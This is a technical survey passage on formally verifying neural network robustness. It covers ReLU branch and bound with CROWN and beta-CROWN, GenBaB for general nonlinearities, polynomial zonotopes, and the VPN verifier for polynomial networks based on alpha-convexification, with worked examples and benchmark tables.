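The task is to prove that y stays above −5. Both ReLUs have inputs between −4 and 4, so intervals bound each output by 4 and give only y ≥ −8. With lines, both weights are negative, so the verifier uses the two secants, (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2:

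y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (4 − s)/2 = −4

The two copies of s cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is also exact, since y = −4 at the input (2, 2). (Bunel and colleagues print −3 as the refined lower bound, which must be a slip.)

The slopes of the lower lines can be chosen freely, but a poor choice can make the bound very loose. Proving that y ≤ 0 in the same example requires the lower lines, which give y ≤ (α₂ − α₁)s when their slopes are α₁ and α₂. If the slopes are equal, the bound is 0, which is exact. If α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the bound is 4.

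*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the slopes as parameters and improves them by gradient steps. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a true bound, so the verifier can stop after any step. If the limits l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. But the slopes also affect the limits of neurons in later layers, so adjusting all the slopes together can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

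Optimizing the slopes sped up the search more than processing many pieces at once on a GPU did. Xu and colleagues timed the variants on a network with 3,172 ReLUs that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. On the easier instances, a search based on linear programming took 522 seconds on average. Batching on a GPU with fixed slopes took 587 seconds, optimized slopes without batching took 94, and optimized slopes with batching took 12.

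### Splitting at zero

When the bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and considers two cases. In one, t ≥ 0 and y = t, and in the other, t ≤ 0 and y = 0. Neither case needs the triangle, so the neuron contributes no further error. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex and Planet, are versions of this search.

With N undecided ReLUs, the search ends after at most 2ᴺ fully decided cases, each of them a linear program with an exact answer. The example has two ReLUs and therefore four cases:

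| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in this case | Output | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | s ≥ 0 | −s | −4 |
| off | on | s ≤ 0 | s | −4 |
| on | on | s = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | s = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest of the four minima is −4, the exact answer. When both ReLUs are on, the conditions s ≥ 0 and −s ≥ 0 leave only the line where s = 0. In a real network, many combinations of on and off ReLUs have conditions that no input satisfies.

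A verifier that ignores these conditions can get stuck. Xu and colleagues give the example of

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x)

on [−1, 1], with two separate neurons that happen to compute the same thing. The output is always 0, and the task is to prove that it is never negative. In the case where the first neuron is off and the second is on, f is −x. If the verifier only sets the neurons and lets x range over the whole interval, it gets a lower bound of −1. No neurons are left to split, so it can never finish the proof. The conditions x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 would have told it that x = 0. Xu and colleagues prove that plain line bounds make the search incomplete for this reason, and that checking the fully split cases with a linear program repairs it.

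*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the conditions into the lines. In a case where t ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βt from its lower bound, for some β ≥ 0. The bound stays valid because βt isn't negative. In a case where t ≤ 0, the verifier adds βt. In the stuck case above, the first neuron is off, so x ≤ 0 and the verifier may add x to the bound −x, which gives 0 and completes the proof. The verifier uses gradient steps to set β and the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting search is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

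This method is fast because it processes a huge number of branches very quickly. On the same CIFAR-10 network, now over 100 instances of mixed difficulty, the search based on linear programming took 2,368 seconds on average, created about 1,000 branches, and ran out of time on 36% of instances. The β-CROWN search averaged 118 seconds, created about 208,000 branches, and ran out of time on 3%. It therefore handled each branch roughly 4,000 times as fast. Even 208,000 branches is very few compared with the 2³¹⁷² on/off patterns the network has in theory.

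Quick-to-compute bounds combined with many splits can also prove more images robust than slower bounds without splitting. On one handwritten-digit network, a semidefinite relaxation (slower to compute than the linear program but usually tighter) needed more than 20 hours per image and proved 43.4% of the images robust. β-CROWN proved 70.5% robust in about 21 seconds per image. No method could have proved more than 76.5%, because an ordinary attack succeeded on the rest.

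### Lines around a square, planes around a product

The backward substitution works for any activation function, given a lower line and an upper line for each neuron. For a square, both lines can be derived in one step.

If t lies between l and u, then (t − l)(u − t) is never negative. Multiplying it out gives the secant:

t² ≤ (l + u)t − lu

And (t − p)² is never negative for any number p, which gives the tangent at p:

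t² ≥ 2pt − p²

The point p is a free choice, like the slope α of a ReLU. The secant lies above the parabola by (t − l)(u − t), which is largest halfway between l and u, where it equals

(u − l)²/4

This error is small on a short interval. On an interval of width 0.1, the largest gap is 0.0025 for a square neuron, compared with 0.025 for an undecided ReLU centered on zero. But every square neuron has a gap, while only undecided ReLUs do.

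The network t₁² + t₂² from earlier, with t₁ = x₁ + x₂, t₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs in [−1, 1], shows how well this can work. Its true maximum is 4. Both t₁ and t₂ lie in [−2, 2], where the secant is the flat line at 4, so the first bound is 8 and intervals would have done just as well. Now split both neurons at zero. In the case where both are positive, the secant on [0, 2] is 2t, and

t₁² + t₂² ≤ 2t₁ + 2t₂ = 4x₁ ≤ 4

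The other three cases are the same by symmetry, so four cases give the exact answer. Splitting the input box into sixteen pieces and using intervals only tightened the bound to 4.25.

The answer is exact even though the parabolas are still curved, because the maximum occurs at points such as t₁ = 2, t₂ = 0, where each neuron is at an end of its interval and its secant meets the parabola.

A product of two quantities needs planes instead of lines. Let x lie between a and b, and y between c and d. Each of the following products is nonnegative, and multiplying it out gives one bound on xy:

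| Nonnegative product | Bound on xy |
|---|---|
| (x − a)(y − c) | xy ≥ cx + ay − ac |
| (b − x)(d − y) | xy ≥ dx + by − bd |
| (x − a)(d − y) | xy ≤ dx + ay − ad |
| (b − x)(y − c) | xy ≤ cx + by − bc |

This is the standard envelope for a product, often named after McCormick, and it is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. The largest gap between the product and either bound is (b − a)(d − c)/4, at the center of the rectangle. Halving the range of one factor halves the gap, and halving both ranges divides it by four. A product-based network only multiplies and adds, so CROWN can bound it using only these planes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose a different relaxation, α-convexification, for their verifier.

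The same idea works for higher powers. An even power is convex, so the secant lies above it and the tangents lie below. An odd power is concave below zero and convex above it, so on an interval containing zero the verifier has to look for a line that touches the curve at one point and passes through an end of the interval. In every case, once the interval is short, the gap between the bounds shrinks with the square of its width.

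A parabola would fit a square neuron perfectly, and CROWN allows quadratic bounds on an activation. The reason to use straight lines instead is that with quadratic bounds, the last step would be to minimize a quadratic over a box, which the maximum-cut example showed is NP-hard.

### A split leaves some error behind

Splitting a square neuron's interval at the midpoint reduces the largest gap to a quarter of its original size, and splitting each half again reduces it to a sixteenth. The gap never reaches zero, and whether this matters depends on how close the margin comes to zero.

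The example of Xu and colleagues shows this clearly if you replace its ReLUs with squares and add a small constant δ:

f(x) = x² − x² + δ on [−1, 1]

The margin is δ everywhere. Anyone who expands the polynomial sees this at once, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately does not. On a piece of width w, it bounds the first square from below by a tangent and the second from above by the secant. The best tangent is the one at the midpoint, which is parallel to the secant, and the resulting bound is

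δ − w²/4

So the proof succeeds only when every piece is narrower than 2√δ. If the margin δ is 0.01, repeated halving must produce 16 pieces. If δ is 0.000001, it must produce 1,024. With ReLUs in place of the squares, two pieces are enough for any δ, because both neurons are linear on each piece once the verifier cuts the interval at zero.

This is a particularly bad case, since the margin is tiny at every input. For

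f(x) = 2x² − x² + δ

the margin is tiny only near x = 0. The verifier can then discard every piece that doesn't touch zero as soon as it appears, and each round of halving leaves just two pieces to work on.

| Margin δ | ReLU version | x² − x² + δ | 2x² − x² + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 128 | 14 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | never finishes | never finishes |

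*Number of pieces in the finished proof that f is never negative.*

The difference can be much larger with more inputs. For example, if a network has ten inputs, each with its own pair of cancelling neurons, and the total margin is 0.01, the ReLU version has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. With squares, the ten errors add up, so the pieces must be even narrower, and the proof needs at least 10¹⁵ of them.

Given enough time, branch and bound with straight-line bounds decides every polynomial instance except those whose minimum is exactly zero, where the lower bound can keep approaching zero without reaching it. For ReLU networks, branch and bound in exact arithmetic also decides instances whose minimum is zero, because its final linear programs are exact.

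The usual remedy is for the user to set a small tolerance. The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues stops once the gap between the best known output and the lower bound is smaller than this tolerance. If the margin is very close to zero, the algorithm then shows only that the minimum is within the tolerance of zero. In practice, a time limit usually ends the search long before the gap is that small.

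### GenBaB

GenBaB is the most developed version of this search for networks that aren't piecewise linear. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built it into α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB uses the line bounds described above, with multipliers for the split conditions. For products, it mixes the envelope's two lower planes in an adjustable proportion, does the same with the two upper planes, and tunes both proportions by gradient steps.

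Shi and colleagues introduce a new way to choose where to split a nonlinearity. The only sensible place to split a ReLU is zero, but a curve can be split anywhere. They choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. Finding this point during the search would take too long, so they build a lookup table beforehand. For each nonlinearity in the network, they step through possible intervals between −5 and 5 in small increments and store the best splitting point for each. The search then uses the entry for the nearest interval. Building the table takes between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per network, and the same table works for every input.

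For t² the table would be superfluous. With the tangent at the midpoint, the area between the lines is a quarter of the cube of the width, so a cut at p leaves

(p − l)³/4 + (u − p)³/4

which is smallest when p is exactly in the middle. Higher powers, which bend more sharply in some places than in others, could benefit from the table.

The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split. The best split raises the final bound the most, but computing the new bound for thousands of candidates would take far too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During its first pass, it stores a pair of linear bounds for every neuron, written directly in terms of the network's input. To score a split, it updates only the bounding lines of the nonlinearities that the neuron feeds into, then uses the stored bounds to express the result in terms of the input. An older score, which Bunel and colleagues designed for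 ReLUs, drops the linear terms at that point and is much less accurate on curves.

For most of their tests, Shi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist attacks and let each pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. They removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove and those that an attack could break, kept up to 100 of the rest, and allowed 300 seconds for each. The percentages are therefore shares of these harder instances, not certified accuracies.

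Among the ordinary layered networks, the largest gain was on a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons each. The verifier proved 4% of the instances without splitting and 60% with GenBaB. Most of the gain came from the new score. With splits at midpoints, the verifier proved 9% using the older score and 56% using the new one, and the lookup table added the last four points. On a wider sine network, with 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB raised the result from 4% to 22%.

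Shi and colleagues tested no networks with polynomial activations. The closest were networks that combine multiplications or squares with other nonlinearities. These include LSTMs (which process a sequence step by step), vision transformers (which process an image as a set of patches), and networks from a benchmark that checks whether a network's plans for running a power grid satisfy the grid's physical constraints. Some of these networks also contain ReLUs, and for those Shi and colleagues ran a second search that split only on the ReLUs.

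| Network | No splits | ReLU splits only | All splits | Not ruled out by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, photographs, 32 neurons | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, photographs, 64 neurons | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
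| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power grid | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

*Number of instances proved.*

For the vision transformers, comparing the middle two columns shows that splitting the ReLUs alone gives almost all of the improvement. Splitting the products, squares and other curves adds one or two instances per network. The LSTMs have no ReLUs, and the search gains two to five instances out of 100. Splitting products therefore helps, but these results don't suggest that it works as well as splitting ReLUs. The sine result is more encouraging for polynomials because a sine is also smooth and curved everywhere. However, a sine stays between −1 and 1, while a power can grow from layer to layer and widen the intervals in later layers.

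### Sets with curved sides

Another way to verify a network is to carry a set of possible values forward through the layers. The set is usually a zonotope, which *From Points to Sets* (2026) defines as a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own parameter between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. So does a ReLU that is always on or always off for the values in the set, but a ReLU that could be either must be approximated, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains.

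A square forces one too. If t = c + rβ, with β between −1 and 1, then

t² = c² + 2crβ + r²β²

and a zonotope has no place for β². Since β² lies between 0 and 1, one can replace it with ½ + ½β′, where β′ is a new parameter that has no connection to β. This introduces an uncertainty of total width r². As r is half the width of the interval, that is (u − l)²/4 again, the same error as with the secant and tangent.

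A polynomial zonotope keeps β² as it is. It consists of all points of the form

C + Σ (a product of powers of α₁, …, αₚ) · Gᵢ + Σ βⱼHⱼ

where C, the Gᵢ and the Hⱼ are fixed vectors or matrices and every α and β lies between −1 and 1. Several terms can share the same α, so the set can record that two neurons depend on the same input. The sum or product of two such sets is again a set of this kind. In the example t₁² + t₂², with x₁ and x₂ as the parameters, the cross terms cancel and the set gives the exact maximum without any splits.

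This is in effect the expanded polynomial again, and the number of terms can explode in the same way, so a practical tool has to merge the small terms into the independent parameters βⱼ and accept some error. Even with an exact set, the verifier must still find the smallest margin in it, which for a polynomial network is the original problem.

The sets do work well when only a few parameters matter. In *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) used them on networks built as analog circuits, which compute with electric currents instead of numbers. Small manufacturing differences change the weights of such a network, so Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues model each weight as a cubic polynomial in two transistor properties, plus a little noise. At every layer, they multiply these uncertain weights by the set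 of possible values.

On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, 1,000 random simulations of the circuit took about 23 hours per input, while the set calculation took 3.4 seconds. Across the four networks, the computed sets contained 97.8% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs. Some outputs fell outside the sets because the model covers only variations of up to three standard deviations, so the proofs hold for the model but don't cover every chip a factory might produce.

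The digit network classified 93% of the test images correctly without variation. Its verified accuracy was 81% for variations of up to one standard deviation, 64% for up to two and 28% for up to three.

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues compared the two kinds of set on an example from a flower-classification dataset. They could prove the correct answer with the polynomial zonotope, but the ordinary zonotope was too large and crossed the decision boundary. This is only one example, and they had to simplify the circuit model for the ordinary zonotope, which can't represent the higher powers. The networks use ReLUs, so the polynomials in this experiment come from the weights, not the activations.

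## Complete verification of product-based polynomial networks

The lines and planes of the last section enclose one nonlinearity at a time, and their errors add up across the network. In 2022, Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced VPN (Verification of Polynomial Networks), the first verifier for networks built from products. VPN relaxes the whole margin in one step.

VPN relies on the margin being smooth, so that it has a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues measure how sharply the margin curves up or down. VPN bounds the downward curvature on the box and adds enough upward curvature to cancel it. The resulting function is convex, never exceeds the margin on the box, and has a minimum that is easy to find.

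### Making the margin convex

Gradient descent on an ordinary function can stop in a local minimum that is far from the lowest point. On a convex function this can't happen, because every local minimum is a global one. The margin g of a polynomial network is usually not convex, so on a box where each input zᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, VPN replaces it with

g_α(z) = g(z) + α Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(zᵢ − uᵢ)

for some number α ≥ 0. Inside the box, zᵢ − lᵢ is never negative and zᵢ − uᵢ is never positive. Every added term is therefore zero or negative, and g_α is a lower bound on g.

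The second derivative of each added term is 2α, which raises every eigenvalue of the Hessian by 2α. A smooth function is convex on a box if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues there. So g_α is convex as soon as

α ≥ −½ λ_min

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue the Hessian of g has anywhere in the box. (If λ_min isn't negative, g is already convex and α can be zero.) Adjiman and Floudas introduced this construction, α-convexification, in 1996 for general optimization problems.

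The simplest example is g = z₁z₂ with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 everywhere, and α = ½ is enough:

g_α = z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1) + ½(z₂² − 1) = ½(z₁ + z₂)² − 1

This function has its minimum, −1, along the line z₂ = −z₁ and rises on both sides. The product also reaches −1 at the two corners on that line, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the lower bound is exact. The two functions agree at all four corners and differ most at the center, where g is 0 and g_α is −1.

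Plain intervals also give −1 here, so this example doesn't show what the extra work buys. For that, put the product inside a network. The recursion can't produce z₁z₂ alone, but one hidden unit can compute z₁(z₂ + 1) and another z₁, which gives the margin

g = z₁(z₂ + 1) − z₁ + 0.1

Let both inputs range over [−0.1, 0.1]. With interval bounds, the first term lies between −0.11 and 0.11 and the second between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives an inconclusive lower bound of −0.11 on the margin. VPN keeps g as it is, so the two copies of z₁ cancel. Its lower bound is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, which is again exact and proves that the margin is positive.

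### Why small radii work

The gap between the margin and its convex version is

g − g_α = α Σ (zᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − zᵢ)

Each term is largest halfway between lᵢ and uᵢ, where both factors equal the radius ε. With d inputs, the largest possible gap is therefore

α · d · ε²

For z₁z₂ on [−1, 1]² this is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1, the gap at the center.

Suppose the radius shrinks to a tenth. The change in the margin that an attacker can cause shrinks to roughly a tenth, since for small changes it is proportional to ε. The gap shrinks to a hundredth. At small radii, then, only images whose worst-case margin is very close to zero are difficult. The factor dε² for the datasets that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used shows how quickly this changes:

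| Dataset | Inputs d | Radius ε | dε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.026 | 0.53 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 1/255 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.19 |
| STL10 (larger photographs) | 27,648 | 1/255 | 0.43 |

These figures are slightly pessimistic because a fully black pixel can only get brighter, so its interval is half as wide and it contributes a quarter as much.

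The actual error is often much smaller than the largest gap, because it depends on the gap at the point where g_α has its minimum. The correction is zero at every corner of the box, and its slope in any one input is at most 2αε. If the margin's slope in input i is steeper than that everywhere in the box, the correction can't reverse it. The margin and g_α then have their minimum at the same end of that input's interval, where the correction for that input is zero. Only the other inputs contribute error, at most αε² each. As ε shrinks, more inputs meet this condition, and once all of them do, the bound is exact.

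### Bounding the curvature

VPN still needs a safe value for α, but finding λ_min exactly over a whole box is a hard optimization problem. VPN therefore bounds λ_min using interval arithmetic on the derivatives.

One hidden unit computes xₙ = (wₙ · z + 1)xₙ₋₁ at step n, starting from x₁ = w₁ · z. The product rule gives its gradient and its Hessian:

∇xₙ = xₙ₋₁wₙ + (wₙ · z + 1)∇xₙ₋₁

∇²xₙ = ∇xₙ₋₁wₙᵀ + wₙ∇xₙ₋₁ᵀ + (wₙ · z + 1)∇²xₙ₋₁

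The Hessian of the margin is a weighted sum of the Hessians of the hidden units. Evaluating this sum with interval arithmetic gives two matrices, L and U, which contain lower and upper bounds on each entry of the margin's Hessian.

Infinitely many matrices fit between L and U, and VPN needs one number that is below all their eigenvalues. It uses a result from 1998 by Adjiman and colleagues, who defined the lower-bounding Hessian

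L_H = (L + U)/2 − diag(r)

where rᵢ is half the total width of the intervals in row i. In words, take the midpoint of every interval and then lower each diagonal entry by the uncertainty in its row.

Let H be any symmetric matrix between L and U. Each entry of H differs from the midpoint of its interval by at most half the interval's width, so every diagonal entry of H − L_H is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it to L_H cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of L_H is therefore at most that of H.

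For example, let g = z₁²z₂ on [−1, 1]². The rows of its Hessian are (2z₂, 2z₁) and (2z₁, 0). Three entries range over [−2, 2] and the fourth is zero, so all the midpoints are zero and the row uncertainties are 4 and 2. L_H then has −4 and −2 on the diagonal, which gives α = 2. The true smallest eigenvalue is −1 − √5, about −3.24, so α = 1.62 would be enough. With α = 2, the lower bound on the margin is −4, while the true minimum is −1. If the radius is reduced to 0.1, the curvature is also ten times smaller, and the lower bound is −0.004, while the true minimum is −0.001.

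Adjiman and colleagues also allow a separate αᵢ for each input. In this example, that gives α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 1, which improves the bound from −4 to −3. On trained networks of degree below 5, however, Abad Rocamora and colleagues got tighter bounds from a single α. This is probably because the separate values come from summing absolute values along each row of the Hessian, which ignores signs and can greatly overstate the curvature when the matrix is large and its entries partly cancel.

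### An eigenvalue without the matrix

For a 96-by-96 color image, the Hessian has about 764 million entries. VPN uses an eigenvalue of a matrix this size but never constructs the full matrix.

It uses the power method, which starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by the matrix, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The part of v that lies along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest and soon dominates. The growth per multiplication then converges to that absolute value, the spectral radius ρ. (VPN multiplies twice before it compares vectors, because a negative eigenvalue flips the sign each time.)

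The power method only requires the product L_H v, and the structure of the network makes this cheap. If you unroll the Hessian formula, each hidden unit contributes one term per step, of the form

δₙ(∇xₙ₋₁wₙᵀ + wₙ∇xₙ₋₁ᵀ)

where the number δₙ is the unit's output weight times the factors (wₘ · z + 1) of all later steps m. VPN carries an interval for δₙ backward through the steps. Each term is built from outer products abᵀ, and multiplying one of these by v takes a dot product and a rescaling, since (abᵀ)v = a(b · v). The row uncertainties come from the same routine with a vector of ones in place of v.

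The computation needed for one multiplication is proportional to N · d · k for a network of degree N with d inputs and k hidden units. For a degree-4 network with 25 hidden units on the 96-by-96 images, N · d · k is about 2.8 million.

VPN then sets α = ρ/2. This is safe because no eigenvalue of L_H is below −ρ, but it makes α larger than necessary when the eigenvalue of largest magnitude is positive. For example, z² is convex on [−1, 1], so α = 0 would give its exact minimum, 0. Its Hessian has spectral radius 2, so VPN would take α = 1 and get a lower bound of −1. A second run of the power method, on L_H with ρ subtracted from each diagonal entry, would find the smallest eigenvalue and avoid this loss.

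Two numerical errors can also make the lower bound slightly too high, and therefore unsafe. After finitely many steps, the power method can only underestimate ρ, and gradient descent that stops early can only overestimate the minimum of g_α. The second error is easy to repair because a convex function lies above its tangent plane at any point, so the plane's minimum over the box, which has a simple formula, is a safe lower bound. For α, a strict proof would need a safety margin.

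### The search

VPN takes the rival classes one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. For each it computes α once, on the starting box, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take the box with the lowest lower bound and cut its widest input in half.
2. Run gradient descent on g in each half, moving any input that leaves the box back to the edge. If this finds a point where the margin is zero or negative, robustness fails and the search ends.
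3. Run gradient descent on g_α in each half. If the minimum is positive, discard that half.

When no boxes are left, the network is robust against that rival. The starting value of α stays valid for every smaller box, since every Hessian in a smaller box also occurs in the starting box. For networks of degree 2 the Hessian is constant, so recomputing α would give the same value. At higher degrees, recomputing α for each box could give a smaller value, but each box would take longer.

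The search converges because the gap shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Suppose the true minimum is some δ > 0. In a box whose sides are at most s, the gap is at most αds²/4, so VPN discards the box once s is below 2√(δ/(αd)). Repeatedly cutting the widest side brings every box to that size after finitely many cuts. If the true minimum is negative, the boxes around the lowest point eventually become small enough that the margin is negative throughout, so any point in them is a counterexample. The argument does not cover a minimum of exactly zero. In practice, VPN also stops when its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other and decides by the sign of the upper bound, so its verdict on a margin that close to zero is not a proof.

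Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove the same convergence for a search that uses plain intervals as its lower bound. That search is also complete, but it verified no images in their experiments.

Completeness is of little practical help with hundreds of inputs, because cutting one input barely changes the bound. A cut reduces one of the d terms in the gap from ε² to ε²/4 and leaves the others unchanged. On a 784-pixel image, this lowers the largest gap by about 0.1%. Halving the gap on every piece would require cutting two thirds of the pixels, which would produce 2⁵²³ boxes. VPN's success on images therefore depends mostly on how tight the first bound is.

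### Speed against a general solver

Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can find the exact minimum of a quadratic function over a box. This limited the comparison to networks of degree 2, each with 16 hidden units. They trained the networks without adversarial training and used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The networks correctly classified 96.1% of the digits, 46.0% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 36.2% of those from STL10. VPN had 60 seconds for each rival class, and Gurobi ran until it converged.

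| Dataset | Radius | VPN, seconds | Gurobi, seconds | Proved by VPN | Left open by VPN | Proved by Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00725 | 1.8 | 16.6 | 924 | 0 | 924 |
| MNIST | 0.013 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 890 | 0 | 890 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 267 | 12 | 270 |
| MNIST | 0.06 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 155 | 16 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/610 | 1.0 | 328 | 370 | 0 | 370 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 1.0 | 250 | 277 | 0 | 277 |
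| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.9 | 88 | 28 | 5 | 31 |
| STL10 | 1/610 | 5.1 | out of memory | 220 | 0 | – |
| STL10 | 1/255 | 3.6 | out of memory | 113 | 3 | – |
| STL10 | 4/255 | 1.4 | out of memory | 1 | 1 | – |

*Average time, and number of images proved robust.*

On CIFAR-10, VPN was about 100 to 300 times as fast as Gurobi, partly because it could stop once it had determined the minimum's sign, while Gurobi computed the exact minimum. But Gurobi settled every image that fitted in memory, including those VPN left undecided at the larger radii. It ran out of memory on STL10 because it needs the polynomial written out in full.

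### Tightness against intervals and zonotopes

For higher degrees, Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their method with interval bounds and DeepT-Fast, a zonotope method that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021 for verifying transformers. DeepT-Fast bounds products more tightly than intervals do. For MNIST networks of degree 2 to 7 with 25 hidden units, they computed one lower bound per image with each method, without splitting, and measured how far each bound fell below the lowest margin that gradient descent found.

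At small radii, α-convexification gave much tighter bounds than the other two methods at every degree. This advantage disappeared at large radii, as expected from the factor ε², and for high degrees even plain intervals gave tighter bounds. However, attacks succeed on nearly every image at those radii, so there is little robustness to verify.

They also ran the full search with each kind of bound on convolutional networks of degrees 2 and 4, with a time limit of 120 seconds.

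| Dataset and degree | Clean accuracy | Radius | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 98.6 | 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 98.6 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| MNIST, degree 4 | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 63.5 | 1/255 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 63.5 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
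| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 62.6 | 1/255 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 62.6 | 2/255 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| STL10, degree 4 | 38.1 | 1/255 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

*Certified accuracy in percent. The upper bound is the share of images that are classified correctly and that no attack broke.*

In six of the seven rows where anything was left to prove, VPN came within about two percentage points of the upper bound, and within 1.2 points at radius 1/255. The exception is the degree-4 network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where VPN proved 16.5% of the images robust and left another 14% undecided. Judging by the attacks, this network is slightly more robust than the degree-2 network at the same radius, yet VPN certified far fewer images for it.

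The gap to DeepT-Fast probably comes from when each method bounds the quadratic terms. A zonotope keeps the linear part of each product exact but encloses the quadratic part of each hidden unit separately. VPN first adds up the curvature of all the hidden units, so upward curvature in one can cancel downward curvature in another. For degree 2, this sum is exact.

VPN takes longer than DeepT-Fast to reach its more accurate results. It needed between 14 and 2,481 seconds per image, compared with 0.5 to 26 for DeepT-Fast. The largest figure, more than 40 minutes, is for STL10, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only the first 360 images. It exceeds the 1,080 seconds allowed by a limit of 120 seconds for each of nine rival classes because VPN checks the time only between iterations.

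Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test the planes that CROWN-style verifiers use to bound products. Those planes also keep the linear terms, so they would have been a stronger baseline than intervals.

### Limits on size and degree

To isolate the effect of image size, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained three degree-4 networks with 25 hidden units on STL10 images at different resolutions and verified them at radius 1/255.

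| Image size | dε² | Clean accuracy | Certified by VPN | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 96 | 0.43 | 35.1 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.19 | 35.6 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.05 | 31.8 | 17.9 | 18.0 |

VPN left fewer cases undecided on smaller images, as the formula for the gap predicts. The networks also became harder to attack, so resolution affects the network's robustness as well as the verifier's performance.

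Degree is the more serious limit. On fully connected digit networks, VPN certified 88.0% of images at degree 5 with 81 hidden units, where the upper bound was 91.1%. At degree 8 with 70 hidden units, it certified 0.6%, although attacks failed on 91.6%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues blame interval errors that accumulate from step to step. These errors grow as the factors in δₙ are multiplied together. If each factor wₘ · z + 1 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the term from step 2 of a degree-4 network contains two factors, and their product lies between 0.25 and 2.25. In a degree-8 network, the same term contains six factors, and their product lies between about 0.02 and 11.4. The width of these intervals directly affects the diagonal of L_H, and therefore α.

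In theory, the method extends to other architectures. For nested networks, which mix the hidden units with another matrix at every step, the one result Abad Rocamora and colleagues report is 76.2% certified against an upper bound of 76.4%, for degree 2 and radius 0.026. For stacked blocks, where the output of one polynomial feeds the next, they derive an eigenvalue bound but report no experiments. The bound adds the worst curvature of the first block to that of the second, after multiplying the second by the square of how strongly the first block can stretch its input. They say they are far from verifying the best deep polynomial networks.

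### What came after VPN

No successor to VPN built specifically for product-based networks seems to have appeared by December 2026. Chrysos, who is also an author of VPN, and colleagues surveyed these networks in 2025 and described no verifier for them other than VPN. Alexandr and colleagues verify polynomial networks in 2026, but by solving systems of equations.

Researchers have also used similar ideas for smooth networks in general. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) combines derivative bounds with branch and bound, and suggests the power method for Hessians that would take too much computation to write down. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) applies first- and second-order bounds to networks that certify the stability of a control system. These bounds prune much more of the search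 than bounds on the network's value alone, and need only slightly more computation per box. Work on the underlying optimization method also continues, for instance in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* (2026).

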